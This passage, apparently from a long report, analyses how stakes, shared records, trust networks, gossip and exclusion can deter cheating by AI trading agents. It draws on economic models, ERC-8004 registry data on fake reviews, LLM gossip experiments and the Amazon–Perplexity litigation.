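In the model, an agent's reputation level is how good its ratings are, and its maturity is how much evidence supports them. Together they determine the volume, which is the value of the business customers entrust to the agent in each period. An honest agent earns a fee on that volume and pays for the quality of its work. A cheating agent takes a larger share of the volume, called the stealable share, but has to pay a reset cost and rebuild its reputation from almost nothing.

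A better reputation therefore raises both the value of staying honest and the amount the agent can steal. It is easiest to compare the two when reputation changes very slowly. An honest agent then earns about the same fee in every period, and its business is worth volume × fee / (1 − discount factor). Cheating brings in volume × stealable share at once. If no stake is at risk, temptation rises with reputation when

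stealable share > fee / (1 − discount factor)

Gatta and colleagues used a stealable share of 0.7 and a fee of 0.06 in most of their calculations. At a discount factor of 0.90, the right-hand side is 0.6, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. At 0.95 it is 1.2, and a better reputation makes cheating less tempting. With their reset cost of 0.05 and a restart at 1% of the maximum volume, their formulas give these values:

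| Discount factor | Volume entrusted (maximum = 1) | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.66 |

At 0.90, the agent with little business stays honest because the reset cost would take more than a third of what it could steal. The same cost is minor for the agent with the best reputation, and cheating becomes the better choice once volume reaches about 0.45. A customer who picks the agent with the best record may therefore pick the one with the most reason to cheat.

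Customers could reduce the damage by limiting what they entrust to any one agent. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that a buyer who bases payment decisions directly on a reputation score may risk any amount, since the score sets no ceiling. The paper's design limits a group of agents to the credit that honest agents outside the group have extended to it. Adding fake members to the group does not raise that limit.

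The other remedy is a stake, which blockchain systems call a bond. In the model, the stake is a percentage of the volume, so it grows with the amount the agent could steal. With a discount factor of 0.90 and a capital cost of 2% of the stake per period, a stake above 12.5% of volume reverses the effect of reputation, so that a better reputation makes cheating less attractive.

Cheating stops being profitable even earlier, at a stake of about 7%, which closes the gap between 0.60 and 0.66 in the table. An agent that cared only about the current period would need a stake of about 60%, because the prospect of future business would not restrain it.

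A larger stake can reverse the effect of reputation only if its capital cost per period is below 1 minus the discount factor, which is 0.10 here. If capital is more expensive, increasing the stake moves the effect of reputation in the wrong direction. Gatta and colleagues prove that even then, in the slow-change case, a larger stake never makes an honest agent start cheating, as long as capital costs less than the fee. They leave open what happens when stakes are so expensive that honest work is no longer profitable.

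They also solved the full model by computer, without assuming that reputation barely changes. Larger stakes and higher discount factors generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was profitable. In one series with a discount factor of 0.90, a capital cost of 3% and slow changes in reputation, they raised the stake in steps from zero to 30%, and cheating eventually became unprofitable at every reputation.

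The simple formula predicted the limits of that range almost exactly when each period's evidence made up 0.1% of the agent's reputation, but it became less accurate as that weight rose to 10% and 20%. A marketplace where a few recent reviews can greatly change a rating should not rely on the formula.

Stakes also hurt customers. An honest agent has to lock up more money as its business grows, so it gains less from attracting customers and spends less on quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still prevents cheating.

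All these percentages depend on assumed values rather than market measurements. The model follows a single agent and replaces random customer feedback with averages. It also assumes that a cheat always loses reputation and stake. Some frauds in a real market go unnoticed, so stakes there would have to be larger.

### Copies, spare names and forfeiture

Money is easier to reproduce in software than anything else merchants stood to lose. A program can hold a deposit from a trader whom nobody can identify, and the trader can lose that deposit even if it has no body, family or sense of shame.

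A bond can also deter cheating when a trader splits its business among several names. In the earlier example with ten keys, a trader who cheated under one key risked only 1.9 in future business. A bond of 8.1 per key, or 81 in total, would make honesty the better choice again.

Bonds do much less against Sybil identities that only praise their owner. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for agents that work on joint projects, requires a stake of 1,000 units for each registration, so registering 50 fake agents would tie up 50,000 units. But agents get their stake back if they leave with no work pending. At a capital cost of 10% a year, keeping all 50 registered for a week would cost about 96 units. A fee would be a stronger barrier because the attacker would never recover it.

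Copies under a single key cause a different problem, because a thousand of them could each steal 10 on the same afternoon, and a bond of 6.2 would hardly matter. The bond has to cover everything the copies could steal before anyone can stop them. Setting the stake as a share of volume is an attempt to do this.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, have built a system in which the company that runs an agent puts up the money, so the system doesn't depend on whether the agent cares about losing it. The company registers specific promises, such as that its agent will email only people on a list, and sets aside a reserve to pay users if the agent breaks them.

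In one example, the reserve is 1 ether (a cryptocurrency) and each payout is 0.1 ether, so the reserve covers ten claims. Later claims have to wait until the company adds money. A fault that affected thousands of copies would exhaust the reserve long before every victim was paid.

Somebody also has to decide when a trader forfeits a bond. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to bonds because a fee needs no authority to judge anyone's conduct. Hua and colleagues use an independent verifier to check the agent's recorded actions against the promise. Users must post their own bond to make a claim, and they lose it if the verifier finds no violation.

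In tests on three collections of agent tasks, the system found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained violations. This share rose to 79.8% when the software recorded permissions and other important details in a standard form. Companies that kept their promises would sometimes lose money too, because the false-positive rate was between 6.7% and 7.4%.

The system covers only rules that a program can check. *AgentCity* estimates how likely different checks are to catch work that has the right format but the wrong meaning. Comparing digital fingerprints would almost never catch it. Having three agents do the same work would catch it in 33% to 67% of cases, and a human reviewer in 70% to 90%. At a detection rate of one in three, the bond in the example would have to rise from 6.2 to 26.2. If two of the three agents colluded, they could outvote the third, and no bond would be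 large enough.

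## Shared records of past conduct

A cheat loses a bond, or a place in a market that was expensive to enter, only if somebody learns of the fraud. Merchants passed on such news in letters and ledgers. A credit record shows how a trader has met earlier obligations. It might show that a shopkeeper paid three suppliers on time and a fourth two months late. Each supplier who reads the record decides how to respond. One may refuse the shopkeeper's order, another may ask for cash, and a third may ship as usual. In the honesty condition, the record affects *d*, and its readers' decisions determine *w*.

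### What made a report believable

The Maghribi traders' letters included prices, news of ships, and remarks on how particular men had handled other people's goods. The writer had usually dealt with these men or knew somebody who had. He also needed the reader's future business, and a false report could lose it.

Letters between acquaintances were not enough once wholesalers in New York began selling on credit to storekeepers hundreds of miles away. In 1841, a few years after a financial panic had left many of those debts unpaid, the merchant Lewis Tappan opened the Mercantile Agency, which collected reports on storekeepers and let paying subscribers consult them. Most of its early correspondents were local lawyers, who reported in return for debt-collection work from the agency. A small-town lawyer knew from his practice and from gossip which townspeople paid their debts and which owned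 their houses.

Subscribers did not learn the lawyer's name, but the agency knew it and could stop sending him work if his reports proved wrong. The agency could in turn lose paying customers, and merchants could sue it for libel. Subscribers could therefore rely on a report without knowing who wrote it, as long as someone with a reputation to lose did know. The agencies later printed reference books that graded firms by a single key, so that a symbol meant the same thing in Ohio as in New York.

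### How little a label has to show

The economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that strangers can cooperate with very little information about each other, and in a small community with none. If a trader who is cheated starts cheating everyone, and each new victim does the same, the cheating eventually reaches the trader who started it. Traders who foresee this have a reason to stay honest. But this is fragile, since one irrational trader can end honest trade for everybody.

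Kandori's other arrangement gives each trader a label that shows either good standing or the number of rounds left in disgrace. Two traders in good standing deal honestly. If one is in disgrace, the other may take advantage, and the disgraced trader must accept this. Anyone who breaks these rules goes into disgrace for a fixed number of rounds, and a disgraced trader who follows them moves one round closer to good standing. Friedman and Resnick's rule for fixed names is a version with a single round of punishment.

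The label has to depend on the partner's standing as well as on the trader's own conduct. A trader who cheats a disgraced partner has followed the rules and keeps a good label. A plain list of everyone who ever cheated would wrongly include traders who were punishing someone. Otherwise the label can be very simple. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), it is a single bit that only the next partner sees.

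### Records that traders can edit

Kandori's labels are always correct, and nobody can tamper with them. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) analyzes a large population in which traders can edit their own records. They may be able to erase marks, as when a restaurant pays a customer to take down a bad review, or add them, as when a restaurant writes its own reviews. Partners see only the edited record and do not know how long the trader has been in business.

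A trader that can erase marks from its record can cheat and still show the next partner the same record as before. Cheating therefore never worsens its prospects, so the only way to encourage honesty is to improve them after each good mark. They cannot improve forever, because there is a limit to how well partners can treat anyone. A trader close to that limit has little more to gain from honesty and starts to cheat.

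Pei (2024), in an earlier draft under the same title, derives a ceiling on the share of honest trades. Let *s* be the chance that a trader is still in business for the next trade, and let *D* be *s* multiplied by a discount for impatience. The ceiling is then

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *D*) × *D* × (best payoff − worst payoff) / (smallest gain from cheating)

In Friedman and Resnick's game, payoffs run from −1 to 2 and cheating always gains 1, so the last fraction is 3. With an impatience discount of 0.95 per trade, the formula gives these values:

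| Expected number of trades in a trader's life | Highest possible share of honest trades |
|---|---|
| 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.57% |

The true share may be lower still. This reverses the usual expectation that a longer future makes people more honest. But the ceiling depends on more than the number of trades. An agent that trades a thousand times an hour hardly discounts the next trade, which raises the ceiling again. The danger comes from traders that operate for much longer than the period their principals care about, such as a program that runs for years for an owner who cares about this week's takings.

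Letting traders add marks to their own records leads to a similar result by the opposite route. A trader that can write its own praise can immediately give itself any good record it might have earned later, so its prospects never improve, and only the threat of a worse record can keep it honest. If marks are sometimes wrong, honest traders get bad ones too and gradually lose the good standing they had to protect. But if marks are perfectly accurate and nobody can erase them, a strict rule works, under which traders deal honestly only with partners who have no fraud on their record. Extra praise doesn't help a cheat then, because the bad mark is still there. In a market that cannot stop fake praise, accurate and permanent complaints therefore matter most.

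A few dishonest sellers can also damage a record system for everyone. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023) models a patient firm that can pay to erase its past actions. Customers cannot tell how many actions are missing, and reputation fails to keep firms honest even if only a small fraction can supply bad goods and erase the evidence.

Traders with lives of medium length can do better than those with very short or very long lives. In an example from the 2024 draft, traders start as juniors and become seniors once they have dealt honestly with someone. Seniors cheat everyone. Juniors deal honestly with seniors, and sometimes with each other, in order to become seniors. If lives are too short, juniors don't have time to benefit from becoming seniors. If lives are too long, almost everyone is a senior, so seniors rarely meet juniors they can exploit.

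This cooperation is meagre, much like the dues required of Friedman and Resnick's newcomers. It also requires that a trader gives up less by being honest when the partner cheats. An ordinary shop has the opposite incentives, since customers buy more when the goods are good. Pei proves that, under those incentives, a seller who can erase marks never supplies good products in any equilibrium that survives small private differences in what traders want.

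### When a record should expire

A permanent record keeps *d* high because the record reaches customers who arrive years later. Expiry dates also work badly against software, which can wait them out as easily as it can wait out a probation. If bad marks do expire, it is better for them to expire after a number of honest trades than after a number of months.

There are still good reasons to forget old records. An old mark may describe a model that the principal has since replaced, or a mistake that nobody will repeat. Harsh rules can also discourage traders from sharing information. Pei cites work by Ali and Miller (2016) on traders who choose what to reveal about earlier partners. Because traders have reasons to hide past frauds, a community that forgives can sustain more cooperation than one that permanently excludes cheats.

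The way old defaults drop off a record also matters. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) studied lenders who see only a borrower's recent history. If the record shows the exact date of a default, lenders can profit by lending to someone whose default is about to drop off, because that borrower will soon have a clean record to protect. This shortens the punishment by one period. The same reasoning then applies to the period before, and so on until defaulters face no punishment. A vaguer record, which shows a recent default but not its date, prevents this.

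Pei also points out that his model stays the same if traders never leave but a system wipes their records at random. A registry operator could therefore use random wipes to make an agent that might run forever equivalent, in the model, to a trader with a medium-length working life. The wipes would have to be truly random, because an agent that could choose the timing would clear its record right after committing a fraud, which is whitewashing.

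### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agent registries, is the largest attempt so far to give agents a shared public record. It provides for three registries, which cover identities, customer feedback and independent checks of an agent's work. Xiong and colleagues collected everything in the first two on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registrations and about 155,000 feedback records. The third registry was not yet running on any of the three chains.

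| Measure | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
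| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of entries have no link to a description of the agent. On BNB Smart Chain, most entries have a valid file, but one template for a trading agent accounts for about 49,000 registrations, almost all of them on that chain. Xiong and colleagues describe small shares of agents as having a live endpoint, meaning an address where software can reach them. Even these shares are overstated, because they include any agent whose file lists a service, whether or not that service would answer. Registrations have continued to grow, and *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain markets by October 2026.

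Anyone can post feedback about an agent except its owner or authorised operator, and an owner can get round this ban by opening another wallet. Reviewers don't need to have bought anything or put down a deposit. Feedback consists of a number and up to two free-form tags, and the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. Reviewers can withdraw feedback but not delete it.

The ratings have no common scale like the credit agencies' key. Some people using the tag "review" scored from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100. On Base, 730 entries in the same number field were revenue figures, some close to 5,000. The field also accepts enormous positive and negative numbers. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. Limiting scores to 100 would prevent this, but the typical agent would still need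 only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

Few reviewers showed that they had dealt with the agent. Between 98.7% and 100% of feedback came without a payment proof or a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also checked the ledger on Base and found that 93.8% of reviewers had never sent anyone a payment of the kind x402 uses. They could not match payments to agents, so some of the remaining 6.2% may have paid someone other than the agent they reviewed.

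Among agents on Base with payments that could be traced to them, the median had received only $0.70, but that is still 259 times the cost of a fake review. ERC-8004's specification warns that an unfiltered average of reviews is vulnerable to Sybil identities, and it leaves the filtering to outside services, few of which exist yet.

### How reliable the flags are

A new wallet normally needs some of the chain's own currency before it can pay the fee for posting a review. On all three chains, Xiong and colleagues looked up who had sent each reviewer's wallet its first funds. They flagged two reviewers as part of a possible coordinated campaign if they could trace both back to the same source, directly or through other wallets.

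This method can flag innocent people, because a cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, and a platform may give every new user a little money. The study excludes funders that are smart contracts (programs on the blockchain), but it does not mention excluding exchanges, and it gives no error rate. The method also misses anyone who funds each wallet from a different source.

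The behaviour of the largest groups still makes coordination likely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 feedback records about 312 agents, and 73% of the scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. After that, 79 of the wallets were never active again. The main rule did not catch this group because its immediate funder was a contract.

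Coordinated feedback can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Among agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged records lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of these reviewers may be running automated checks or filling the registry with test data. Whatever the reason, 20 reviews from one source give a buyer only one independent opinion.

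### Good names for sale

An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The transfer clears the agent's payment address, but the feedback stays with the identity, so a buyer of the token also gets its reputation.

Such sales can also keep traders honest right up to retirement, as the economist Steven Tadelis showed in a 2002 model. A retiring trader can sell a good name, but one last fraud would destroy its value. Old owners in the model therefore have as much reason to work hard as young ones. But a good name is weak evidence about its current holder, because able traders cannot outbid less able ones for it.

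Whether a cheat profits from buying a good name depends on how much it can steal before the news spreads. With *h* = 1 and *D* = 0.95, an honest buyer who starts trading at once would pay at most 20 for a name with a clean record. One fraud brings in 11, the extra gain of 10 plus the ordinary profit of 1, so buying the name at that price to cheat once loses money. Two frauds before the first complaint bring in 22, which makes the purchase profitable, and an agent that can serve many customers at once can easily commit two.

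Transfers are public, so a careful buyer could ignore feedback from before the latest transfer. But many transfers are innocent. One platform's account registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. A seller can also hand over the cryptographic key itself, which leaves no trace. In Tadelis's model, letting customers see that a name has changed hands may make matters worse, because the name then sells for less and its original owner has less reason to protect it.

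### Which repairs restore what merchants had

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed unit and range for every tag, which would give the records a common key like the agencies'. They also suggest replacing the average with a median or a trimmed average, so that a single absurd number could not distort the result. But a median becomes unreliable once about half the records are false, and on two of the chains more than 90% of feedback came from flagged reviewers.

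They also propose requiring each review to refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. This would restore the condition that the reporter had dealt with the person he described. Current payment proofs do not achieve this because nobody checks them. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of the feedback with a proof and the same share of the feedback without one.

Checking the payment proofs would rule out few of the flagged reviewers' reviews that include one. Of the 770 records on Base with a payment proof, 669 pointed to real payments. Only 57 of the 770 came from unflagged reviewers, so at least 612 of the reviews with real payments came from flagged ones. Nearly all of those payments went into one shared escrow account, which holds money until a job is done, so the payments alone did not show which agent had earned them.

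Proof of payment does not show that a review is honest. A seller can pay itself from a second wallet and get the money back, less any fees, as in the circular payments that Ling and colleagues traced. A rival can buy something cheap to complain about it. An honest customer may praise data that later turns out to be false, and unhappy customers may say nothing. Pei cites research on eBay in which well under 1% of reviews were negative, although a survey found far more dissatisfied buyers.

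Merchants' reports were credible because a merchant who made a false one would also lose something. To restore this condition, Xiong and colleagues suggest that reviewers post a stake and forfeit it if somebody successfully disputes the review, or that reviews count for more when the reviewer has spent more. The stake requires a judge who can tell an honest mistake from a lie. Weighting by spending avoids this requirement but favours anyone who can make large payments that eventually return to them. Xiong and colleagues also propose capping the combined influence of wallets with a common funder, but a cheat could evade the cap by using several funders.

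A company that compiles its own ratings could take the place of the old credit agency. Helixa, for example, calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the registry's average. It can lose users if its scores are unreliable, whereas someone who rates agents from an anonymous wallet loses nothing by rating them badly.

### Trust networks and AgentValve

*AgentValve*, published in October 2026, describes a design with no public score. Each agent extends a limited amount of credit to agents it trusts, and a buyer can pay a stranger only if a chain of such credit connects them. Suppose two honest agents have each extended 10 units of credit to a dishonest seller. The seller can create any number of fake agents that extend 1,000 units to one another, but honest buyers can have at most 20 units at risk with the whole group at any moment.

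A payment of 5 reserves 5 units of credit on every link along its route. If the buyer is satisfied, those units become available again and the buyer extends 5 units of new credit directly to the seller. If the buyer complains, the reserved units disappear from every link, so even agents who only vouched for the next agent on the route lose credit, much as a merchant who recommended someone by letter lost standing when that person defaulted. The system also makes false positive reviews nearly harmless, because they create credit only from the false reviewer.

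The system still depends on a few agents, called trust roots, that everyone assumes to be honest. They extend the first credit, so they act as the kind of authority that Douceur thought a large network needed. A new seller pays a nonrefundable fee and receives the same amount of credit from a trust root, so it would gain nothing by stealing that amount once.

The designers tested a prototype on artificial networks and on a network of 1,055 accounts built from Ethereum transactions, adding up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simple scoring rules, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of fakes, while under AgentValve it did not grow. The scoring rules were weak baselines, and the result follows from the design's mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the software works as intended.

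Dishonest buyers can also destroy other agents' credit by complaining about good service. They first have to earn credit by paying honest sellers, and the damage per unit paid cannot exceed the maximum number of links in a route minus one. On the Ethereum network, with routes of up to eight links, the average damage was 3.6 units for each unit paid.

The more serious problem is that the system blocks a lot of honest trade. In a sample of 100 payments on the Ethereum network, only 50 went through under the loosest limits tested. Another 44 could not go through under any limits because too little credit connected the two sides. In a dense artificial network of 8,192 agents, all the sampled payments went through. A trust network is therefore least useful in a young market of strangers, where buyers need it most. Approving the simplest kind of payment also cost between $0.04 and $0.21 on Ethereum,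 while most x402 payments are for ten cents or less.

The limit also rises with each successful sale, because the satisfied customer extends new credit equal to the payment. After 1,000 successful sales at 1 unit each, buyers may have 1,000 more units at risk with the seller at the same time. This creates the temptation that Gatta and colleagues found in agents with the best reputations.

Finally, the limit applies to losses at any one moment, not to the total over time. If a buyer has not complained by a deadline, the program treats the silence as neutral and makes the credit available again. A seller whose false data takes weeks to expose can therefore steal the same amount many times without exceeding the limit.

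## Exclusion from trade, and shame

The victim of a fraud will usually stop trading with the cheat, but losing one customer rarely costs the cheat more than the fraud brought in. Under exclusion, traders whom the cheat never harmed also refuse to trade with the cheat, which economists call multilateral punishment.

A merchant who refuses to trade with a cheat gives up a possible deal because of somebody else's loss. The best-known explanation of why merchants did this comes from research on the Maghribi traders, the Jewish merchants of North Africa who screened newcomers through apprenticeships.

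### The Maghribi coalition

A Maghribi merchant in Old Cairo could sell goods in Palermo without travelling there by using a trader in Palermo as his representative. The merchant could not see what price the goods fetched, so the representative could report a lower one and keep the difference. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Greif (1989) argued that courts offered limited protection against this and that the traders relied on what he called a coalition. Members hired only each other as representatives, and none of them would hire a man who had cheated any member. They did not hold it against someone if he cheated a known cheat, and the same exception applies to Kandori's labels.

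Four things have to be true for this to deter fraud:

- News of a fraud reaches the merchants who might hire the cheat next.
- Merchants who lost nothing still prefer to hire someone else.
- The cheat cannot come back as a stranger.
- The cheat earns less outside the group than inside it.

Some of the traders' letters survive. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) describes how, around 1040, a merchant in Old Cairo accused his representative in Tunisia of keeping the revenue from a sale. The representative complained that people had turned hostile and that everyone who owed him money was conspiring to withhold it. The merchant also threatened to tell Jewish communities in east and west about him, especially in Jerusalem, where most communities had somebody to pass on the news.

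Another trader, Khalluf ben Musa in Palermo, sold an associate's pepper at a low price and later got a higher price for his own. He shared the difference with the associate, although he had no legal duty to do so and was planning to do less business with him. Greif infers that Khalluf was protecting his reputation among the other traders.

### Why refusing a cheat can pay

Greif's explanation rests on what it costs to keep a representative honest. A man with a clean record expects years of work, with this merchant or another, while a known cheat expects nobody else to hire him and so has less future income to lose. A merchant who hires the cheat anyway has to pay him more to keep him honest. The explanation therefore doesn't require merchants to be loyal to each other, or to believe that a man who cheated once has a bad character.

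In the earlier example, suppose a representative can steal 10 and *D* is 0.95. If he has a clean record and can always find another job, his future work is worth 19 times his pay, so any pay above about 0.53 per trade keeps him honest.

Suppose that one merchant hires a known cheat whom nobody else will employ. After each trade, there is a 10% chance that the job ends for some unrelated reason, such as the merchant's bankruptcy. The cheat's future work is then worth only about 5.9 times his pay, so the merchant has to pay him about 1.70 per trade, instead of the usual 0.53, to keep him from stealing again.

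Each merchant therefore refuses to hire the cheat out of self-interest, and nobody has to punish merchants who hire cheats. But he refuses only because he expects the others to refuse too. If merchants expected only the victim and his friends to care, a known cheat could expect as much future work as anyone else and would cost no more to hire. Greif calls the first expectation collectivist and the second individualistic. Either can persist once people hold it, so good records do not guarantee that a group will exclude cheats.

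Replacing a representative also has to be easy. If finding a new one takes months, a merchant who is the only person to know about a small fraud may prefer to keep the representative who committed it.

### The dispute over the coalition

*Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (Edwards and Ogilvie 2008) argues that no such coalition existed. The Maghribi traders often formed legal partnerships that set out each partner's share of the profits. They took disputes to Jewish courts and sometimes to the Muslim authorities, who could send soldiers to make a debtor pay. They also did business with outsiders. The later journal version accepts that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates, but finds that it was neither exclusive nor clearly bounded.

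Greif replies that he never denied that the traders used courts. He claims that courts did little to stop distant representatives from cheating, and he finds only four such disputes in Jewish courts among all the studies that Edwards and Ogilvie cite. They translate one letter as saying that a trader was accused in court, but Greif says that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered. He also denies that he ever described the coalition as exclusive, which is hard to reconcile with his 1989 definition, under which members hired only members. His reply therefore describes a looser arrangement than his original article did.

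The argument about pay applies to any market for agents that meets its premises, regardless of what happened in Cairo. But the Maghribi traders do not prove that exclusion works without courts. Even on Greif's account, courts made frauds public, helped to define what counted as cheating, and settled accounting disputes that might otherwise have led to boycotts. Agents that trade for a few cents have no court to do this.

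### How the premises fare among agents

News can reach every agent within seconds. Edwards and Ogilvie stress that multilateral punishment needs information to reach all members of a group quickly and accurately. Greif sets a weaker condition, that merchants be able and willing to find out about a man before hiring him. Software agents meet this condition more easily than merchants who had to wait for ships, since a buyer can look up a seller before every purchase, but much of what it finds may be forged.

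Self-interested refusal to trade with cheats also carries over fairly well to AI agents. If most buyers avoid a seller, its owner has less to lose by cheating again, so other buyers have reason to avoid it too. A fault in one agent's software is also likely to recur, which gives buyers a further reason to refuse. Greif's model leaves this reason out because it treats all representatives as equally inclined to cheat.

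Buyers have less reason to refuse a known cheat when little is at stake. Someone who spends two cents on an answer may not care about the seller's past. Safer payment can also weaken exclusion, although it reduces the damage from each fraud. If escrow cut the amount a cheat could steal from 10 to 3, a known cheat would need about 0.51 per trade to stay honest, and a seller with a clean record 0.16. The difference would fall from 1.17 to 0.35, so a much smaller discount would persuade buyers to go back to the cheat.

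The premise that a cheat cannot return as a stranger is the weakest for agents. When the Maghribi trader Abun ben Sadaqa fell into disgrace, he signed a letter with the name of his North African birthplace to stress that he belonged to the group. He could not have invented a new origin and kept his old contacts. An agent that trades under a key can replace it, unless the key can be traced to a principal or costs a lot to obtain.

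Whether expulsion leaves a seller worse off depends on how many markets share their records. A seller expelled from one registry can register on another blockchain or sell to buyers who never check its record.

### Experiments with gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents would shun cheaters of their own accord. In their system, ALIGN, agents post public messages about how others have treated them.

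The main game has nine agents and 36 rounds. In each round, one agent can pay 1 unit to give another agent 5 units. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never return the favour. In the gossip condition, the recipient then posts a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Every agent can read all the messages. In the control condition, the same agents play without messages.

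Agents take turns as donor and recipient. If everyone gives only to agents with a clean record, a donor who gives can expect to lose 1 now, gain 5 the next time as recipient, then lose 1 again, and so on. Zhu and colleagues show that giving is better than refusing if the discount factor is at least 0.2, the donor's loss divided by the recipient's gain. They set the discount factor at 0.99 in their model.

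They tested four chat models and four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows the share of rounds in which donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Type | No gossip, no known end | Gossip, no known end | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 8% | 60% | 0% |
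| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models when the game had no known end, though the results for Gemini and Qwen varied widely between runs. In a smaller game where both partners chose at the same time, cooperation with gossip ranged from 17% for LLaMA to 100% for DeepSeek's reasoning model. Agents also generally earned more with gossip in an investment game and a simulated market.

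Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that never gave or posted anything. The others gave to it less often as its refusals mounted. In another test, two defectors praised each other and spread false complaints about everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than this pair.

Every agent kept one name throughout these tests, so no defector could return under a new one. The game also delivered every message to everyone and was the only place to earn anything. The experiment therefore tested only whether the models would report bad behaviour and act on such reports.

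The incentives also strongly favoured giving. By Zhu and colleagues' formula, a donor with a clean record can expect about 198 units, while a donor who refuses saves 1 unit and then gets nothing. Even so, three of the eight models donated in fewer than three-quarters of the rounds. Shunning a defector was also easy because it saved the donor 1 unit, whereas a buyer who shuns a cheap seller usually has to pay more elsewhere.

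Kandori's theory needs only a simple label for each trader, but when a 1 or a 0 replaced the messages, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents knew in advance which number meant good. Even when they knew, several models cooperated less than they did with messages. Messages could also be wrong, as when an agent running on Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing.

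Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, separated the effects of exclusion and gossip. They used agents built on GPT-4o to imitate an earlier experiment with people. In groups of four, each agent received 10 points per round and could put any number of them into a common fund, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. After each round, the agents moved to new groups.

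In one version, agents could gossip by sending a note about a group member to that member's next partners. In another, they could also vote to exclude a member, and two votes excluded an agent for a round, in which it earned nothing. Gossip alone raised contributions. The threat of exclusion raised them further only when the prompt made the agents consider which strategy would maximise their long-term earnings. When the prompt asked about their feelings instead, they contributed less under the threat of exclusion than with gossip alone. In the original experiment, people contributed most when they could exclude each other.

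This suggests that exclusion has little effect on an agent that does not work out what it would lose by being excluded. A principal can work this out for the agent, but only if the principal keeps track of what the agent is doing.

When Cross and colleagues also let agents talk before each round, group contributions rose from about 35.8 points to 38.2 out of a possible 40. The gain was largest in the first round, before the agents could learn what to expect from each other's behaviour. A marketplace might similarly help its members by announcing from the start which conduct leads to exclusion.

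### Exclusion by a platform

A large platform can exclude a trader without waiting for thousands of merchants to reach the same decision. Amazon has tried to do this to the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping agent buys goods on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected to the agent using its site at all, although the agent had not been caught cheating other traders.

A court temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned that decision in August (PYMNTS, *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon*, 2026). The appeals judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). They reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses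 injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026).

The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then returned to court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that was contradicted by evidence from its own servers. Constantin (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, that Amazon had also blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from its store.

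The August ruling concerned a temporary ban, and the case continues. For now, American retailers can still try to keep agents out by technical means, but they cannot count on hacking laws. If the law treats an agent's visit as a visit by its user, a shop that wants to exclude the agent has to distinguish it from the customer using it.

Exclusion by one platform may also harm an agent less than it seems. Muse still had plenty of other places to shop, and in late November it placed more than half of the agent orders that Forter counted at its own merchants.

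A platform may also have reasons to exclude an honest agent, for example because it helps customers compare prices elsewhere. This weakens deterrence, because an agent that expects to be excluded however it behaves gains little by behaving well. A platform that wants exclusion to deter fraud therefore has to give honest agents some assurance that they can stay.

### Shame as a separate cost
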